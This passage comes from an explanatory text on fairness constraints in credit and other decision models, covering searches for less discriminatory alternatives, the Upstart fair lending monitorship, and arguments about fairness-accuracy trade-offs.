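If the lender sets a floor of 0.80 on the ratio, it has to drop the first model, and it picks the second over the third because the second earns a profit of 98 rather than 90. With a weighted sum, the choice depends on w. Moving from the first model to the second lowers profit by 2 and raises the ratio by ten steps of 0.01, so the move is worthwhile if w is above 0.2. Moving from the second to the third lowers profit by 8 for the same improvement in the ratio, so w has to be above 0.8.

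A floor guarantees a minimum ratio no matter how much profit the lender gives up. The lender would have to choose the second model even if it earned only 91. A floor also doesn't reward exceeding the minimum, so the lender would choose the second model over one with a ratio of 0.95 and a profit of 97.9. The UK's rule on insurance renewal prices is a limit of this kind.

A weighted sum takes the cost into account, but it can miss a reasonable compromise. If the second model earned 94, no weight would select it, because the first model would win when w was below 0.5 and the third when w was above 0.5. A floor of 0.80 would still select the second model.

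The approval ratio may also be the wrong measure to constrain. In *Modernizing Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) argue that the law has focused too narrowly on approval rates and interest rates, and should also cover how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group. A lender that bought better data on people with thin credit files could narrow the gap in accuracy between groups, and might profit from doing so.

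### Why similar models can treat groups differently

Sometimes a lender can shrink the gap in approval rates between two groups without losing profit. Suppose 80 out of 100 applicants in each group would repay. One model approves all 80 of them in group A, along with 10 people who will default, but approves only 60 people in group B, all of whom will repay. Another model approves 70 people who will repay and 5 who will default in each group. Both models approve 140 good borrowers and 10 bad ones, so they earn the same profit. The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's is 0.67 with the first model and 1 with the second.

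Real models rarely offer such a clean swap, but developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. It arises partly because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, as Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*

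Multiplicity matters in disparate impact cases. A company that shows its model meets a business need can still lose if the other side produces a *less discriminatory alternative*, another model that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups. The CFPB removed this test from its credit rules in 2026, but it still applies under some other laws, including the Fair Housing Act.

### How lenders search for an alternative

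*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how American lenders test for discrimination. Most of those who described a search for a fairer model said they removed one input at a time, retrained the model and checked whether the gap between groups shrank. A few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those whose performance was within 1% to 2% of the original.

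Many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build their models, because they fear a claim of disparate treatment. This slows the search. One engineer described model builders who were told to change a model but could not see the results it had failed on. Another lender lets its builders use an automatic bias check, but limits the number of runs so that they cannot work out applicants' race by trial and error.

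*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a more systematic method. As Laufer and colleagues describe it, the method works with linear models, which add up points for each input. It searches for a model with a smaller gap while limiting both refusals of people who would repay and approvals of people who would default. The search uses a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation method that can handle yes-or-no decisions. Because the search uses one fixed dataset, the improvement may be smaller for new applicants.

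Laufer and colleagues show how serious that problem can be. If nothing limits how complicated a model may be, someone can always construct one that is perfectly accurate on old data and has no gap on new data. Such a model approves only the people in the old records who repaid, and then approves every new applicant. No lender could use it, so Laufer and colleagues propose that a court ask whether an alternative can *reasonably be projected* to be as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap. The answer depends partly on how complicated the alternative is.

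They also work out when equality must cost something. They measure a model's usefulness, U, as the share of good borrowers it approves minus λ times the share of bad borrowers it approves, where λ reflects how costly defaults are. Some rule with no gap is at least as useful as the existing model if and only if the existing model's U is no higher than

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (r₁ − r₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad borrowers, and r₁ and r₂ are the groups' repayment rates, with r₁ the higher.

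In the example with approval rates of 70% and 50%, each group has 100 people, of whom 81 in group A and 75 in the other group would repay. With the lender's gains and losses, λ is 1.69, which makes U* about 0.96. A lender that knew who would repay would earn 15,600, and could equalise approvals by refusing six good borrowers in group A and still earn 15,000. The lender in the example earns 3,600, far less than 15,000, so a rule with equal approval rates and the same profit must exist. But the lender may have no way to find that rule, because the proof assumes knowledge of who will repay.

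Finding the model with the smallest possible gap is *NP-hard*, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Laufer and colleagues prove that a firm with full information can still find a model as close to the best one as it likes in a reasonable time. This weakens the excuse that a search would be too difficult, at least if tiny improvements don't matter legally.

A simple search can also help in practice. In one experiment on a standard income dataset, researchers retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples of the training data and chose the version with the smallest gap on separate test cases. On average, the gap on a further set of cases fell as they tried more versions, with no loss of usefulness. However, the more versions they tried, the less likely they were to have picked the one that was truly best, because a small gap can be due to luck.

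### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of such a search concerns Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to assess and price loans for banks and investors. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart's use of education data led to higher prices for people who had attended colleges with mainly black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. In December, the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

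Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as other colleges.

Relman Colfax's third report as monitor, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), found no evidence that any single input acted as a close proxy for race, sex or age. It also found that the approval ratio for black applicants was below 0.90, the level at which the monitor had decided to search for an alternative. The exact ratio is confidential.

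The monitor's team searched for alternative models by trying many combinations of Upstart's inputs and adjusting the settings that control how the model learns. An acceptable alternative had to perform about as well as the existing model without creating a serious new gap for another group or making predictions much less accurate for any group.

Upstart measures performance with an error score that covers both default and early repayment, since investors earn less interest when a borrower repays early. The monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points for the existing model's average score, so if the team repeated the test on similar data, the average would fall within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time. The monitor treated any alternative inside that range as performing about as well as the existing model. The table compares the two main candidates with the existing model.

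| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Approval ratio for black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |

Upstart would have earned more from either model because it collects a fee on each loan, but its partners would have borne the expected loss. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, though all three models overestimated defaults in a separate check. Like other lenders, Upstart had no repayment records for people it had refused.

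Model 2 predicted default as well as the existing model did, so its higher error score came from its predictions of early repayment. Model 4 would have refused fewer people who would repay but approved more who would default. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended that Upstart use the same method for future updates.

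Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations but rejected the standard for acceptable accuracy. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, Upstart said the monitor's proposal would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models.

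Upstart compares two models on the same test data and measures the difference directly. Suppose the existing model has errors of 90, 100 and 110 on three sets of loans, and an alternative has errors of 95, 105 and 115. The existing model's average is 100, with a standard error of 5.8, so the monitor's method would accept the alternative's average of 105. But the alternative is worse by 5 on every set, so Upstart's method would reject it.

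Upstart's method is better at showing whether an alternative is less accurate. To test whether the loss of accuracy would matter in practice, the monitor trained two models on older loans. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. This suggests small differences may not last, although the team had used some of the later loans to decide which inputs to remove.

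The standard error is still a poor measure of how much loss is acceptable, because it shrinks with more testing. The monitor calculated that testing on 15 subsets of the data instead of five would cut the range from 10 points to about 5, even though each error would cost investors as much as before. A limit on lost profit would be more direct, but it would depend on uncertain profit estimates.

The monitor had good reason to reject Upstart's stricter standard. Developers tune the existing model to do well on the chosen measure, so a fairer model will usually do at least slightly worse on it. A lender that accepts no loss will therefore rarely adopt an alternative, and the monitor warned that testing could become "window-dressing". Some lenders let an ageing model's performance fall by 5% before rebuilding it, so it is hard for them to call a smaller loss unacceptable when the new model is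 fairer. Upstart replied that it depends more than a traditional bank does on investors who are sensitive to accuracy.

The law did not settle whether a less discriminatory alternative must be as effective as the original model. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), the federal housing department refused to require that alternatives be "equally effective", while some guidance on credit used that phrase. In cases against the lending arms of Honda and Toyota, the CFPB identified alternatives that would have cost the companies revenue. The monitor knew of no court decision about a situation like Upstart's.

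Upstart developed its own search method and said it could substantially reduce gaps, but the monitor did not verify this. Because of the cost, Upstart planned to use the method only when the approval ratio fell below 0.80, and an older method when the ratio was between 0.80 and 0.90. It also proposed a programme with lower rates for applicants from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, but the other parties declined to endorse it.

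### When a fairness constraint makes every group worse off

The monitor and Upstart both assumed that a smaller gap in approvals was desirable. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and colleagues object that formal fairness constraints can harm the people they are meant to help. Their main example is the diabetes survey described earlier. Under a model that uses race and a proper measure of diabetes, 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients are above the 1.5% risk cutoff for testing.

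A clinic that wanted to test the same share of each group could test the 85% of each group at highest risk. The cutoff would then be about 1% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Suppose the expense and inconvenience of a test amount to 1.5 units, and finding a case of diabetes is worth 100. Testing someone with a 1.2% risk loses 0.3 units on average, while not testing someone with a 2% risk gives up an average gain of 0.5. The clinic would therefore test some white patients for whom the test does more harm than good and fail to test some Asian patients who would benefit.

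Requiring equal error rates has a similar effect. With a single cutoff of 1.5%, the clinic fails to test 1.7% of white patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients who do. It can make both figures 0.7% by using a cutoff of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients, but it then tests some white patients unnecessarily and misses more cases among Asian patients.

The loan example shows another way a constraint can fail. The lender could equalise the approval rates by approving more people in group B, which would cost it 3,600, or by refusing 20 people in group A who have a 10% risk, which would cost it 600. A lender that maximises profit subject to equal approval rates will refuse the 20 people in group A, and nobody in group B will gain a loan. Requiring a minimum number of approvals in group B would prevent this, but limiting the ratio of approval rates does not.

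The diabetes example is persuasive because the clinic and the patient want the same thing and the clinic can test as many people as it likes. Most loans meet neither condition. An applicant just above the lender's risk cutoff may benefit from a loan that loses the lender money on average, so a constraint that moves the cutoff can help that applicant.

### Keeping prediction apart from the decision

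Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose that developers first estimate risk as accurately as possible for each group, and that policymakers then decide openly how to act on the estimates. They illustrate the second step with a simulated city that has $10,000 to spend on rides to court. People who miss a court date may go to jail. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more.

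The city can help the most people avoid jail, 730, by giving about 30% of the rides to black residents. If it gives them half, 710 people avoid jail. The number of black residents in that total rises from 220 to 355, while the number of white residents falls from 510 to 355. When the researchers asked 144 Americans to choose a policy, only 19% chose the one that helped the most people. The most common choice was to split the rides evenly, and on average, respondents preferred to give 55% of rides to black residents.

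A weighted objective can represent this choice. Moving from 30% to 50% results in 20 fewer court appearances, or one for each percentage point. Someone who thinks a percentage point is worth more than one appearance should prefer the even split. Keeping the predictions separate from this value lets the city change it without retraining the model, and lets the public see how many appearances each policy gives up.

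Lenders cannot legally use a different cutoff for each racial group, but they can compare the results for each group before choosing a model that ignores race. So they search among models instead of adjusting the decision rule.

### Accuracy at predicting what?

If recorded outcomes are biased, a fairness constraint might make decisions more accurate. Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that accuracy is always relative to the output a developer has chosen. For example, a hiring model may predict how similar an applicant is to people the company hired before. If past managers favoured men, making the model select more women may make it worse at predicting similarity but better at choosing good employees.

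Cofone accepts that fairness and accuracy can conflict, but only when the definition of fairness does not itself include accuracy, the recorded outcome closely tracks what the decision is about, and the record is not biased. He gives the example of a model that detects skin cancer from images, where a biopsy can reliably confirm the diagnosis. If the disease is more common among people with lighter skin, requiring equal rates of positive results will cause wrong diagnoses. He also concedes that equal approval rates can increase defaults when a credit model uses reliable financial data.

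The first condition is too strict. Cofone treats equal error rates as a definition of fairness that includes accuracy, and concludes that they cannot conflict with accuracy. But two groups can have equally high error rates. In the diabetes example, equalising the share of missed cases raised that share for Asian patients and led to unnecessary tests for white patients.

Cofone's argument about biased records is stronger. If the records are biased, a company cannot dismiss an alternative just because it predicts the recorded outcome less well. This does not show that the alternative is better, and Cofone acknowledges that a fairness adjustment could correct too little or too much.

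A constraint calculated from biased records may correct nothing. In the earlier hospital example, where patients are selected by predicted cost, people in group A need four chronic conditions to be selected, while people in group B need five. Suppose that 20% of group A have at least four conditions, while 30% of group B have at least four and 20% have at least five. Suppose also that the hospital predicts cost perfectly. It then selects 20% of each group, with no errors in predicting cost for either. This satisfies constraints requiring equal selection rates and equal error rates, but it excludes the 10% of group B who have exactly four conditions.

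The hospital could instead require that 30% of group B be selected, but it would have to measure illness directly to know that 30% was the right share, and it could then use illness as the target. This requirement also would not correct errors within a group, such as ranking a patient who lives near a hospital above a sicker one who lives far away.

### Constraints as a check on firms

Policymakers can weigh a trade-off openly only if they control the decision. A private lender chooses its own objective, and outsiders may be unable to tell how much weight it gives to equality. A limit on the approval ratio is cruder, but a regulator can check compliance using the lender's decisions and estimates of applicants' race.

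The interviews by Black and colleagues suggest that lenders would do little without outside pressure. A lawyer at one regulated lender said the lender would not even review its models if there were no legal risk. Lenders' business managers usually decide whether to adopt an alternative, and fair lending staff often struggle to persuade them to give up any performance. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Interviewees said regular inspections by federal regulators influenced them more than the threat of lawsuits.

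The interviews also show how a check can become a formality. Lenders mostly tested for gaps by race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law protects other traits. One lender considered a model low-risk if the gaps it predicted between groups were no wider than past differences in their default rates. Several interviewees wanted regulators to state how much performance a lender should give up. A clear number would help fair lending staff win arguments with modellers, but lenders might then give up no more than that amount.

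This is good evidence about why lenders search for alternatives, but not about how many borrowers benefit. Black and colleagues' interviews also predate the CFPB's 2026 rule change, so they cannot show how many lenders will keep searching now that federal pressure has weakened.
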